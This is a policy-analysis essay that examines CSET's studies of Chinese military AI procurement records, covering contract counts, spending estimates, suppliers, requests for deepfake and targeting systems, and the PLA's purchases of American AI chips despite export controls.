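# CSET's evidence on the Chinese military's use of AI and the US-China military balance

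## The question of a US lead, and how Chinese military purchasing records work

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a research organization at Georgetown University in Washington. It opened in January 2019 and studies what artificial intelligence (AI), advanced computing and biotechnology mean for security, writing mainly for US policymakers. It has long studied what AI China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), buy, from whom, and what they hope to do with it. Much of the evidence comes from notices the PLA publishes when a unit asks for a product, invites bids or names the winner of a contract. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) was the first large study of these records, and CSET researchers published bigger ones in 2025 and 2026.

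CSET's work bears on whether AI can give the United States a lasting offset against China, a question in US defense policy. An offset is a technological advantage that makes up for an opponent's strength in numbers or position. China would have the better position in a war over Taiwan, because the island is off its coast and an ocean away from most American forces. *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (Bitzinger, Evron and Yang, 2021) covers the Chinese side in three essays. In his essay, Bitzinger writes that Chinese precision weapons, and the surveillance and command systems that direct them, had been eroding American military superiority for years, especially where US forces must travel far to fight.

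If AI restored that margin and China could not soon copy it, the United States would have its offset. Chinese officers hope AI will give China the advantage instead. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) quotes Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, calling military AI a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. In April 2026, as a committee of the House of Representatives prepared to discuss bills on China's access to American AI chips, McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* used PLA purchasing documents to argue for limiting that access.

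### Four meanings of a lead

An American lead in military AI can mean any of four things, and good evidence for one is not always good evidence for another.

Even military spending is hard to compare between the two countries. China's official defense budget for 2021 was $209 billion, but its last detailed breakdown was for 2017, and the US Department of Defense holds that the published figure omits several major categories of expenditure. AI spending is harder still to compare. Fedasiuk and colleagues point out that the US and Chinese governments define AI differently, release different amounts of detail, count the money differently and pay in currencies with different purchasing power.

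Evron judges procurement by readiness, meaning whether units get enough equipment of sufficient quality, on time and within budget, and can maintain it throughout its service life. Much of the writing on PLA equipment instead focuses on technology, meaning what a country's best laboratories and companies can build, and asks how far China has closed the gap with the most advanced armed forces. Evron thinks this approach can overlook a good deal. A country could catch up in technology and still have badly equipped brigades.

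Adoption means that military units regularly use a system, not just that the military has requested, bought or tested it. A military may sign a contract for image-recognition software and never use it. Outsiders can see little of what either the US or Chinese military has adopted. Bresnick warns that it is difficult to establish where each military stands in developing and adopting AI, let alone to compare the two directly.

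The last meaning of a lead is an advantage in war itself, which is the ultimate purpose of an offset. In its summary of the 2021 study, CSET wrote that it "remains to be seen" how AI might alter the balance of military power in the Indo-Pacific. Purchasing records are mainly evidence of spending and of the stage between having a technology and adopting it. They can show what a unit wanted and what a supplier agreed to sell it.

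### Intelligentization and military-civil fusion

The PLA describes its modernization in three phases. Mechanization, a priority from the 1980s, meant modern vehicles and weapons platforms, at first mostly for troops on China's land borders. Informatization, the main effort since the 1990s, means networks, data and precision weapons, on the theory that the side with better information wins. Intelligentization adds AI and autonomous systems to both. The term appeared in China's 2015 defense white paper, and in 2017 President Xi Jinping told the PLA to speed up the process. The phases overlap considerably. In 2020 the PLA announced that it had "basically achieved" mechanization and set 2027 as the date for being fully mechanized and informatized. Yet the analyst Dean Cheng, quoted by Fedasiuk and colleagues, described some units with drones and data links serving alongside others still moving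 from towed artillery to self-propelled guns. Bresnick notes that the PLA has released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and that definitions of the term remain vague on purpose.

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian firms, universities and technology into military development. Its roots go back to Deng Xiaoping, whose government encouraged arms factories to make civilian goods from 1978. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, trace the present name to President Hu Jintao in 2007. Xi raised fusion to a national strategy in 2015 and emphasized the opposite flow, from the civilian economy to the armed forces. He wants the PLA to use commercial technology, and he wants competition in a defense sector that a handful of state-owned enterprises (SOEs) control. Progress has been uneven.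 CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, called the fusion "primarily aspirational", and Liao and Arostegui (2026), in *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People’s Liberation Army’s Procurement Bottlenecks?*, report that ten state conglomerates still dominate the industry and crowd out private competitors. Chinese officials now use the phrase less in public. According to *The Staged Death of China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, this is because the term had strained relations with Washington, and Beijing still pursues the strategy.

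### From requirement to award

The PLA publishes procurement records because of military-civil fusion. A company that has never dealt with the PLA cannot offer it a product without knowing what it needs, so the PLA opened a website for equipment procurement on January 4, 2015. China Daily's *PLA launches website for military equipment procurement* (2015) describes three tiers of access, for visitors, registered users and certified users. DefenseMirror's *China Unveils Military Weapon Procurement Website* (2015) reports that the department in charge wanted to tie the military and civilian sectors together, break down barriers in procurement and improve competitiveness. People's Daily Online's *China releases weaponry research project information* (2016) reports that the PLA first used the site to publish equipment research projects in August 2016, listing more than 800 with funding of 3.7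 billion yuan (about $557 million).

A naval institute that wants software to identify ships in satellite images might begin by publishing a requirement, a notice that describes what it needs. It may also send out an inquiry to ask suppliers for prices. It then invites companies to bid through a bid solicitation, which CSET's later studies call a request for proposal (RFP). All of these are signals of demand, so they show what the buyer thinks it lacks but don't prove what it has.

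Some purchasing notices describe requirements in detail but omit the sensitive part. A modest example is *软件开发服务项目需求参数公示* (2025), a notice of requirements for a software project at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a PLA university. Among other things, the university wants an upgrade to its system for admitting and training graduate students, down to how students add and drop courses. All the software must run on Chinese hardware and operating software, and the university will own the source code. The university will share the coding standards only with the winning bidder, after the bidder signs a confidentiality agreement.

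The last public step in the process is an award notice. Usually several companies have competed for the award. Less often, the buyer makes a sole-source award, choosing one supplier without considering others. Fedasiuk and colleagues treat awards as signals of supply and, ultimately, of capability, because someone has committed money. A public notice can give the buying unit, intended user, budget and winner, but it usually includes little about technical specifications. Awards are therefore more useful than requests for studying suppliers and prices, but less useful for learning what the PLA wants a system to do.

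A contract award does not prove that the supplier delivered. Liao and Arostegui observe that the PLA releases almost no information on how its contracts turn out, and that the political rank of state-company executives often leads to contracts with vague specifications, weak performance benchmarks and flexible delivery dates. The generals Beijing purged for corruption in 2023 and 2024 included leaders of the PLA's Equipment Development Department, which oversees much of this buying.

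The PLA is secretive, but it publishes many of its purchasing records online, partly to gain bargaining power over its suppliers. The state conglomerates have little reason to please it. In early 2019 it was still paying them cost plus a 5 percent profit for military products, so a supplier with higher costs earned more. Evron writes that open bidding could in principle loosen their hold on orders for non-weapon goods, because a civilian firm can answer a notice directly and has to accept strict terms. But he finds that the conglomerates still monopolize the defense market, and he does not expect that to change as long as state-owned companies remain dominant. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, the CSET study of requests, found that the PLA described sensitive needs openly in some notices, and they think it did so to reach commercial vendors outside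 the traditional defense industry. In testimony to a commission that advises Congress, Kania (2023) said that a policy with so many participants cannot work without public information, though she also saw the authorities tightening their control over that information.

Companies have an incentive to bid even for small public contracts, which can lead to invitation-only or sole-source work that the PLA does not advertise. McFaul and colleagues add that registered suppliers gain subsidies and reputation. In February 2026, the PLA was still using its procurement platform, where it announced a one-year ban on a 266-person IT company for falsified bidding documents, according to *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026).

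### The 2020 collection

For *Harnessed Lightning*, CSET gathered 66,207 purchasing notices published between March 30 and December 1, 2020. The table sorts them by stage and secrecy class and includes the public share, calculated from the counts.

| Type of notice | Public | Confidential | Secret | Total | Public share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 2,705 | 2,509 | 406 | 5,620 | 48% |
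| Inquiry | 12,268 | 659 | 4 | 12,931 | 95% |
| Bid solicitation | 7,508 | 2,767 | 416 | 10,691 | 70% |
| Award after bidding | 15,028 | 1,855 | 356 | 17,239 | 87% |
| Sole-source award | 3,545 | 272 | 30 | 3,847 | 92% |
| Modification or annulment | 2,143 | 600 | 102 | 2,845 | 75% |
| Other | 6,716 | 5,362 | 956 | 13,034 | 52% |
| Total | 49,913 | 14,024 | 2,270 | 66,207 | 75% |

Awards of both kinds come to 21,086, a little under a third of the whole. (The study is not quite consistent about the public records: its text has 49,493 of them and its appendix 45,868, and it works with 18,354 public awards where the table adds up to 18,573.)

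More than half of the requirements are classified, compared with about one in twenty inquiries, presumably because a description of a military gap is more useful to an adversary than a request for prices. Classified requirements can still appear on the site. The South China Morning Post reported a release of more than 2,000 projects in which 531 requirements involved classified information. Every record in CSET's collection has a title, but only the public ones include the details, so researchers can learn little about the rest.

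Chinese law has three classification levels, which Yang translates as secret, highly secret and top secret. CSET calls the lower two "confidential" and "secret". The top level does not appear in the collection.

"PLA purchasing" is also a broader label than it sounds. Of the 18,354 public awards in the study, the PLA's service branches made 3,726, about a fifth. State-owned defense companies, regional commands, research institutes and military academies made the other 14,628. Many of the awards are therefore purchases by one supplier from another, earlier in the supply chain. The goods range from toilet seats and ball bearings to finished CH-4 combat drones.

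### What the public records leave out

Fedasiuk and colleagues think the PLA's largest programs are probably classified or otherwise missing from their data, a gap shared by every study of this kind. The United States defines a "major" acquisition program as one with an expected procurement cost above $2.79 billion over its lifetime, and the public Chinese notices include nothing comparable. Probasco and colleagues likewise identified no requests for a major weapons system among those from 2023 and 2024.

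The gap is systematic because of how China divides military production. Evron, following a Chinese trade report, splits the work into four levels. The main state groups assemble complete weapons and, with their own institutes, build the major systems inside them, such as engines and avionics. Both levels are costly and confidential. Civilian companies mostly supply parts and materials. A company that wants classified work must first obtain a secrecy certificate. According to Yang, it must have existed in China for three years, strictly limit foreign ownership, undergo site inspections and often reorganize. Open notices therefore skew toward small purchases of commercial goods and software, which a newcomer can supply.

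Because of this tilt, any total of public contracts is a minimum for spending, possibly well below the true figure. The share of private firms among the winners is probably higher than their share of military AI work as a whole, since the work reserved for the state groups is the most likely to be missing. The absence of a type of weapon from the notices is weak evidence that the PLA lacks it. Changes in the number of notices over time can reflect what the PLA chooses to publish as much as what it buys. McFaul and colleagues therefore decline to call their own collection of awards representative.

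It has also become harder for outsiders to check the work. The requests behind the 2026 study are no longer online. Probasco and colleagues also consider the documents sensitive, and quote from them without citing individual notices. They ask readers with questions about a source to contact them.

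## What the Chinese military bought: contract awards in 2020 and in 2023–24

CSET has searched the PLA's award notices for AI twice, first in its 2020 collection and later in one from 2023 and 2024.

### How 18,354 awards became 343

For *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk and colleagues searched the titles of the 18,354 public awards in their collection for 14 keywords. A few keywords were narrow, such as "computer vision", but others were very broad, such as "automatic", "unmanned" and "learning". The search found 523 contracts, but "learning" had matched military education as well as machine learning, and "automatic" had matched factory machinery. The researchers read through the matches and removed 180, leaving 343, or 1.9 percent of the public awards.

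They defined AI broadly, counting off-the-shelf drones, automatic weather monitoring and "intelligent" power distribution, though they excluded drone wing parts and "intelligent welding systems". Nearly all the vehicle contracts use the word "intelligent", but the notices rarely make clear what that means or whether it involves machine learning. Some of the 343 contracts may well be for ordinary remote-controlled aircraft.

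The PLA's five service branches awarded 188 of these contracts, about one in 20 of their public awards, compared with about one in 100 for the other buyers. The largest single buyer was the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), a state-owned maker of missiles and spacecraft, with 82 contracts. The Strategic Support Force, then the PLA's branch for space, cyber and information warfare, came second with 65.

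Fedasiuk and colleagues then sorted the contracts by use. The "other" row below is what remains after subtracting their seven categories.

| Use | Contracts | Share | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles | 121 | 35% | "Drone swarm targets" for the Ground Force, $900,000 |
| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | 63 | 18% | Software to process text in several languages |
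| Predictive maintenance and logistics | 38 | 11% | A packaging system for bullets, $275,000 |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | 8% | A drone for microwave reconnaissance and jamming, $160,000 |
| Simulation and training | 22 | 6% | A simulation service for the navy's aviation university |
| Command and control | 15 | 4% | A decision-making model for battalions and companies |
| Automatic target recognition | 14 | 4% | A database of typical targets at sea |
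| Other | 41 | 12% | An accelerator card for AI computing |

The categories are rough. To check them, the researchers had Elicit, an AI research assistant, label the contracts using examples they had already coded. Its labels matched theirs half the time, and 62 percent of the time after one researcher reviewed the disagreements and recoded some contracts.

The low number for command and control is surprising, since Chinese strategists expect AI to transform battlefield decisions. Fedasiuk and colleagues think the most important command projects are probably classified. The few projects they found details on seemed designed to help officers make decisions rather than to replace them.

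### Reading the PLA's aims from its purchases

Fedasiuk and colleagues concluded that the PLA particularly wants AI to erode the American advantage in undersea warfare and to jam or blind American sensors and communications. They relied heavily on research papers, textbooks and company advertisements as well as contracts.

The few undersea contracts included five for autonomous underwater vehicles and others for seabed mapping and software to recognize targets at sea. Tests outside the procurement records give a better idea of progress. In 2020 one Chinese underwater vehicle dived below 10,000 meters in the Mariana Trench, and another spent 37 days crossing 1,250 miles of the South China Sea. Finding and following an American submarine is much harder than either, and CSET had earlier judged that such systems had "a long way to go". There is good evidence that the PLA is interested, but little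 that it can yet threaten American submarines.

The case for jamming begins with doctrine, in which PLA writers describe a kind of war won by paralyzing the enemy's networks, without having to destroy its forces. *China invests in artificial intelligence to counter US Joint Warfighting Concept*, Fedasiuk's article for a defense news site, cites a Chinese textbook that compares American battlefield networks to the human nervous system. Some purchases fit this doctrine well, such as "electromagnetic weapon" payloads for small drones.

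*Harnessed Lightning* concludes that a "plurality" of the contracts were for information operations and control of the electromagnetic spectrum, but its own tally lists 29 of these and 121 for vehicles. Fedasiuk wrote that "dozens" of contracts were for cognitive electronic warfare, meaning systems that learn to recognize and counter signals. That is hard to reconcile with a total of 29 for the whole category, which also includes software for monitoring public opinion and for cyber defense. He also noticed that none of the contracts focused on resilient networks or secure datasets, and interpreted this as a Chinese weakness. It may be one, but a military would have good reason to keep such work secret.

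### From 1.9 percent to $1.6 billion

Only 205 of the 343 notices give a price. Those contracts total $49 million and average about $240,000, ranging from $1,300 for an alarm system to $3 million for a platform that manages drone data. Adding an estimate for the unpriced contracts and scaling from eight months to a full year would bring the total to roughly $120 million.

CSET nevertheless estimated that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, about 13 times as much. The calculation is short:

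1. In 2017, 41 percent of the official defense budget went to equipment. The same share of the $209 billion budget for 2021 would be $86 billion.
2. AI accounts for 1.9 percent of public contracts, and 1.9 percent of $86 billion is $1.6 billion.

The second step assumes that AI's share of contract notices equals its share of spending, which is true only if the average AI contract costs as much as the average equipment contract. AI's share of spending could easily be smaller, because the equipment budget also covers warships, fighters and missiles. If AI contracts cost half the average, the estimate would be $0.8 billion. Using the service branches' 5 percent instead of the overall 1.9 percent would give $4.3 billion.

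CSET calls the $1.6 billion a floor because much AI money goes to research, which procurement notices don't cover, and because the most expensive AI projects are probably classified. Both points are reasonable, but the notices also leave out much non-AI spending. For $1.6 billion to be a floor, AI would have to make up at least 1.9 percent of the whole equipment budget, including the part outsiders can't see, and public records can't establish that it does. The $1.6 billion is a guess that could be too high or too low, and the only firm minimum is the $49 million in priced contracts, if the PLA paid them in full.

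### Whether China spends as much as the United States

CSET also described Chinese military investment in AI as "roughly equivalent to that of the U.S. military". The South China Morning Post reported that the PLA could be spending "as much or even more". The comparison is between Chinese spending of $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion and American spending in 2020, which Fedasiuk and colleagues put at $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion for AI and another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems.

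The $2.7 billion figure comes from Acharya and Arnold's *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (2019). It is an upper limit on the Chinese military's spending on AI research in 2018 and does not cover purchases. China's finance ministry reported $120.7 billion of science and technology spending that year but did not explain $44.8 billion of it. Acharya and Arnold assumed that all the unexplained money was military, though they thought this highly unlikely. Following an earlier study, they counted about 60 percent of it, or $27 billion, as research and development. They had no data on the share that went to AI, so they used a range of 1 to 10 percent from their work on civilian agencies. This gave an estimate of $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion, which they held with "very low certainty". They asked readers to take only orders of magnitude from their figures.

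The percentage borrowed from civilian funding is itself open to dispute. The Science and Technology Policy Institute (STPI) examined much of the same funding and found that 0.7 percent of the money in China's national key research programs was for AI, whereas CSET had found 3 to 13 percent. STPI concluded that nobody could credibly estimate China's wider non-defense spending on AI research. If the military share were also about 1 percent, the $2.7 billion ceiling would fall to $0.3 billion.

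The $1.6 billion is an estimate of equipment purchases, and the $2.7 billion is a ceiling for research spending two years earlier, so they can't be the two ends of one range. A full account of Chinese spending would add purchases and research, after removing any overlap.

More than a third of the Chinese contracts are for vehicles, so the comparable American figure has to include unmanned systems. The table includes them, and divides the Chinese $1.6 billion among the groups according to the number of contracts in each.

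| | China, by CSET's method | United States, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| AI without vehicles | $1.0 billion | $0.8–1.3 billion |
| Unmanned and autonomous vehicles | $0.6 billion | $1.7–3.5 billion |
| Both together | $1.6 billion | $2.5–4.8 billion |

On these figures, the two countries appear to spend about the same on AI alone, while the United States spends much more on unmanned systems and in total. The Chinese figures still have all the weaknesses of the $1.6 billion estimate, and the American totals cover research as well as procurement. American estimates also vary widely with the definition of AI. Acharya and Arnold cite a plan to spend $4 billion on defense AI research in fiscal 2020 alone. In 2019, MIT Technology Review took their work to mean that the United States could be outspending China on military AI. Two years later, their upper figure helped support a claim of parity. At most,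 this evidence shows that neither country was clearly spending ten times as much as the other.

### Similar shopping lists

*U.S. and Chinese Military AI Purchases*, published by CSET in 2023, compared what the two militaries were buying, not how much they spent, using 300 American and 119 Chinese contracts from the same months of 2020. Both militaries gave comparable attention to similar uses, especially autonomous vehicles and surveillance, and both had bought little for command and control. The American contracts went to 249 suppliers and the Chinese contracts to 102, many of them small in both countries. Universities won 14 percent of the Chinese contracts and 3 percent of the American ones.

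CSET's summary doesn't explain why it counts 119 Chinese contracts when *Harnessed Lightning* counted 343. The researchers may have removed purchases by state-owned companies, which have no close equivalent in Pentagon records, but that would explain only part of the difference, because the service branches alone accounted for 188 contracts. A stricter definition of AI could explain the rest. It would also lower the spending estimate, since the 2021 formula would yield less than $0.6 billion for 119 contracts.

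The similar priorities are some evidence that neither military had found an important use for AI that the other was ignoring. They don't show that the two militaries had similar capabilities, and CSET warns that the two procurement systems differ greatly and that the pandemic disrupted purchasing in those months.

### The larger collection from 2023 and 2024

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related awards for their 2025 study. They searched for notices using a long list of Chinese keywords, then ran a second keyword test on the title of each match and separately classified the notice with an OpenAI language model. A person decided the cases where the two results disagreed. The 2,090 awards with prices total $535.5 million.

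This is nearly three times as many awards per month as in 2020, but the increase is weak evidence of a change in PLA buying because the later collection used a broader definition. It includes data processing and hardware that might support AI, and its title keywords include "software", "server", "data" and "simulation".

Comparing 2023 with 2024 within the later collection is safer. Some notices from early 2023 are missing, so McFaul and colleagues compared May to December of each year. Awards rose 20 percent, from 1,039 to 1,249 (the study prints 16 percent). Their total value rose 12.5 percent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. PLA demand seems to have been growing steadily.

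Contracts with a listed price averaged about $256,000 in 2023–24, only slightly more than the $240,000 average in 2020. But any large AI programs started between those periods would probably not appear in public notices.

### Who supplies the PLA

In the 2020 records, 331 contracts listed a supplier, with 273 different suppliers among them. Of these suppliers, 166 (61 percent) were private companies. Two-thirds of the private companies were founded in 2010 or later, and most had fewer than 50 employees. The busiest suppliers won only four contracts each. Fedasiuk and colleagues took these numbers as a sign that military-civil fusion was working.

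The later study seems at first to show the opposite, because state-owned companies and research institutions with defense ties took 11 of the top 15 places. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned maker of military electronics, won 90 contracts. Among private firms, only iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to the speech-recognition company iFlytek, reached 20.

McFaul and colleagues sorted the 338 suppliers that won at least two contracts into three groups. The table's counts of state-owned enterprises and their contracts are calculated from the study's other figures.

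| Supplier | Number | Contracts | Value of priced contracts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |

Private firms were the most numerous suppliers in both periods. In 2023–24 they also won the most contracts within this group, while state companies won the large contracts and 63 percent of the money. More than half of the money state companies won, $132.9 million, went to their own research institutes. One of these, CETC's Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering, won a single contract worth $5.1 million for a big-data system.

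Two choices of method widen the apparent gap between the studies. First, McFaul and colleagues credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent, so CETC's many institutes count as one very large supplier. The 2020 study counted state-owned subsidiaries separately, and they made up about a quarter of its 273 suppliers. Second, the later study classified only suppliers that won more than one contract. Another 1,222 suppliers won one contract each, worth about $148 million combined. If all of those were private, private firms and state companies would have earned about the same amount.

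"Private" is also a loose term here, because a nontraditional vendor is any company that doesn't report state ownership. Sichuan Tengden, which sold its TB-001 combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, is on the list, though its founder was an engineer at a state aircraft design institute and two regional governments invested heavily in it. The sale is still notable because the PLA has historically bought complete weapons systems only from state companies.

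Nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts they are known to have bid on, compared with 63 percent for state companies. McFaul and colleagues think this challenges the belief that state companies face little competition. The evidence is limited because most of the contracts are small and each notice names at most three bidders, leaving out any that ranked lower.

### What the supplier base means for sanctions

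Only 22 of the 273 suppliers in 2020, or 8 percent, were on any of three US restriction lists. The Commerce Department's Entity List limits what US firms can sell to the organizations on it. A Treasury list restricts US investment in certain Chinese companies, and a Defense Department list identifies companies with possible military ties.

A company missing from all three still can't buy whatever it likes, because US policy is to refuse licenses for goods relevant to national security if the buyer is a known military user in China. But military users can be hard to identify. Beijing Zhongtian Yonghua, an unlisted company, distributes measuring instruments from American and Japanese manufacturers, and in August 2020 it won a contract to supply sensor equipment to CASC, which the Pentagon does list. An American exporter could sell to such a distributor without realizing where the goods would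 end up. Fedasiuk and colleagues also found that the PLA bought American-designed chips through intermediaries.

Adding more names would help only up to a point, because small firms are easy to replace and 63 of the 166 private suppliers were founded in 2015 or later. Universities pose a similar problem. East China Normal University won five AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024, though the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, rated it "low risk" for defense ties in its tracker.

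The 8 percent figure exaggerates the gap in one respect, because it counts a tiny software company and a major defense institute equally. The state groups that win the largest contracts are also easier to identify. Washington put CETC's Nanjing institute on the Entity List in December 2022, and the institute kept winning PLA contracts. The listing was meant to deny the institute American technology, not to stop the PLA from buying there, and award notices rarely show whose components are in a product.

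## What the Chinese military asks for, and its access to American chips

The PLA's requests describe what it wants in far more detail than awards do. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. The paper concentrates on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, and leaves most requests for drones, robots, satellites and chips to later studies.

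### How CSET read the requests

The researchers found the notices much as CSET had found the awards for its 2025 study. An OpenAI language model translated each notice into English and extracted the main details. The researchers then read a large subset and checked the translations against the Chinese originals.

CSET's collection of awards from the same two years has 2,857 notices, or roughly one for every three requests. These counts don't show what share of requests led to an award, because the collection of awards is incomplete and a single purchase could appear more than once among the requests, which include early statements of purchasing intent, tenders and requests for prices.

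The label "AI-related" is as broad here as in the study of awards, and requests for running and maintaining networks seldom mention an AI technique. Probasco and colleagues didn't count requests by application, because many notices are too vague to classify or cover several applications. They instead describe where they noticed a concentration. Their finding that the PLA emphasizes ways to counter American advantages is therefore a judgment from reading the requests, and the share of requests behind it could be large or small. Outsiders can't do the count themselves because the documents are no longer online.

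### Command, the sea, space and deepfakes

Command systems were a small part of the AI awards in 2020, but the later requests include many kinds of decision support systems. This software gathers and analyses information and suggests options to a commander. Some systems would use news, social media and business data to forecast unrest, political tension and natural disasters. Another would control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues say these systems appeal to the PLA partly because it doesn't fully trust its officers' judgment.

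American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, choosing a weapon, attacking, and assessing the damage. Most of the PLA's targeting requests concern the first three steps, and a few concern the last. Many of the requests call for data fusion, which combines readings from sensors such as cameras, radar satellites and sonar, so that one sensor can confirm a target that another detects only faintly.

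Much of the maritime work the PLA requested involves modeling normal conditions at sea, including currents, water temperature, salinity, underwater noise and shipping traffic. These models can help a navy spot anomalies, and temperature and salinity also affect sonar performance. Other requests are for software to recognize submarines from sonar data, improve the homing of torpedoes and build 3D images of small underwater objects. Fishing fleets and weather forecasters also need ocean data, but Probasco and colleagues assumed a military or security purpose because the PLA was the buyer. The requests strengthen the evidence from 2020 that the PLA wants to find American submarines, but they don't show that it can find them.

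The space requests include algorithms that work out a satellite's orbit and orientation, and that let satellites in low orbits observe those in higher ones. These notices are shorter than the others and harder to interpret. The "algorithm" in some of them may be ordinary orbital mechanics, not AI, and the Chinese word for "target" can also mean any object a sensor detects.

The requests for deepfakes, or realistic fake video and audio, are much more explicit. One was for a system that would gather video, images, audio and text in at least ten languages into a searchable library, then use the samples to replace faces and generate scenes with voices. Another was for four models to detect deepfakes and three datasets to test them. Some of this equipment was for use inside China, including portable deepfake systems for Tibet. Many other requests were for base security. One of these was for more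 than 1,000 cameras, over 250 drones and over 130 pairs of translation glasses.

### Short deadlines and small budgets

Many requests gave suppliers only three to six months to finish the work, and most had fairly small budgets. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is trying out many prototypes with low expectations for each. In response, they urge the Pentagon to speed up its own purchasing.

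That reading is plausible, but small budgets and short deadlines are also normal for customized commercial software. The PLA's largest programs are probably missing from public notices, so the published contracts will look small and quick even if its other programs are large and slow. The deadlines are good evidence that parts of the PLA can buy software quickly, but weaker evidence that the PLA modernizes faster than the US military.

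Many of the requests also required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out new companies. Probasco and colleagues say the rule isn't universal, since the PLA asked for models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company founded in 2023. But DeepSeek's models are open for others to use, so an older company could win the contract and install one.

The study has no information on how well any of the systems performed, or whether the proposals led to anything the PLA adopted.

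### Requests for DeepSeek and Alibaba models

In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick reported on PLA requests for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They found requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and other Chinese companies. In August 2025, for example, a PLA unit asked for a system built on a DeepSeek model to translate documents, answer questions, analyze flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui Province wanted to connect DeepSeek to a cyber range, a simulated network for practicing cyberattacks and defense.

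McFaul and Bresnick conclude that the PLA is "actively adopting" commercial language models, and later that it "is deploying" them. A request can't establish either claim, because it comes before any contract, delivery or testing. They acknowledge elsewhere in the article that their documents don't support comprehensive claims about adoption. They have shown only that several PLA units wanted these models and had fairly specific uses in mind.

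In October 2025, Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported that the PLA had sought tools based on DeepSeek in dozens of procurement documents over the previous six months. Private companies had won most of the contracts. A senior engineer at the Shenyang institute that designs Chinese fighter jets also said his team was using DeepSeek in its research.

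Military researchers were less sure that the models were ready for combat. The Jamestown Foundation cites Chinese papers that warn of unstable performance on poor networks, tests too small to support firm conclusions, and "over-aggressive target assignments". It says adoption is still at an early stage, which fits the evidence better than "actively adopting".

### The 97 chips of 2020

Language models need compute, the processing power that comes mostly from specialized chips. McFaul and Bresnick argue that American chips help the PLA both when it buys them and when it uses models that Chinese companies trained on them.

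CSET first studied the PLA's own purchases in *Silicon Twist*, published in June 2022. Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu went back to the 66,000 notices from 2020 and looked for AI chips, including graphics processing units (GPUs), which can do many calculations at once, as well as chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture and chips designed for one kind of task. Nearly all the chips they found were American designs from Nvidia, Xilinx (now part of AMD), Intel and Microsemi, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea had made most of them.

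The study's best-known number is 97, which is the number of individual chips in 24 contracts, according to CSET's own summary. Press accounts disagree about what the number counts, and Defense One's *US Chips Are Paving China’s Path to AI Superiority* (2022) describes 97 purchase records. Only 11 of the 24 contracts gave a number of units, according to Wccftech's *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel’s Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army*, so the buyers probably ordered more than 97 chips. The researchers couldn't confirm that the suppliers delivered any of them.

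Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu thought that probably none of these chips needed an American export license under the rules in force in 2022. Those rules depended heavily on who the buyer was, and none of the seven suppliers was on a US restriction list. The researchers recommended that the US and its allies agree on controls based on chips' technical features, because listing suppliers one by one would be like playing "whack-a-mole". They also warned that a full embargo would alienate partners in the region and endanger the American chip industry. In October 2022, the US began to require licenses for the most powerful AI chips sent to China, and it normally refuses to grant them.

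### Chip requests since the controls

McFaul and Bresnick mention hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, though some of it was not under export controls. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, powerful GPUs that Washington doesn't allow into China, to run DeepSeek and Alibaba models in research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures. Another request, in July 2025, was for a server with Nvidia H20s, weaker chips designed for the Chinese market, to run simulations.

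The largest collection of chip records comes from WireScreen, an American company that sells data on Chinese businesses. *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) covers more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them name a specific chip model. Nvidia's A100 appears in 177, more than any other model, although Washington barred its sale to China in October 2022. Another 70 name the A800, a version Nvidia made to comply with the 2022 rules and could sell to China for about a year before Washington barred that too.

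The word "Acquiring" in the title of WireScreen's report overstates the evidence. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) notes that the records show suppliers agreeing to deliver chips, but not whether they delivered them. John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen report, nevertheless told the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. Some of the chips very likely arrived, given how many records there are and how long buyers kept using the same channels, but the number is unknown.

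WireScreen also found signs that the controls had made buying harder. Some tenders failed, suppliers ran short, and the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which works for the PLA's Cyberspace Force, had to withdraw some requests and relist them in another form. Costello thinks the PLA took about a year to adapt. It relaxed some technical requirements and bought through new intermediaries, some of them shell companies. Some units asked for American chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, so that the purchase would look domestic.

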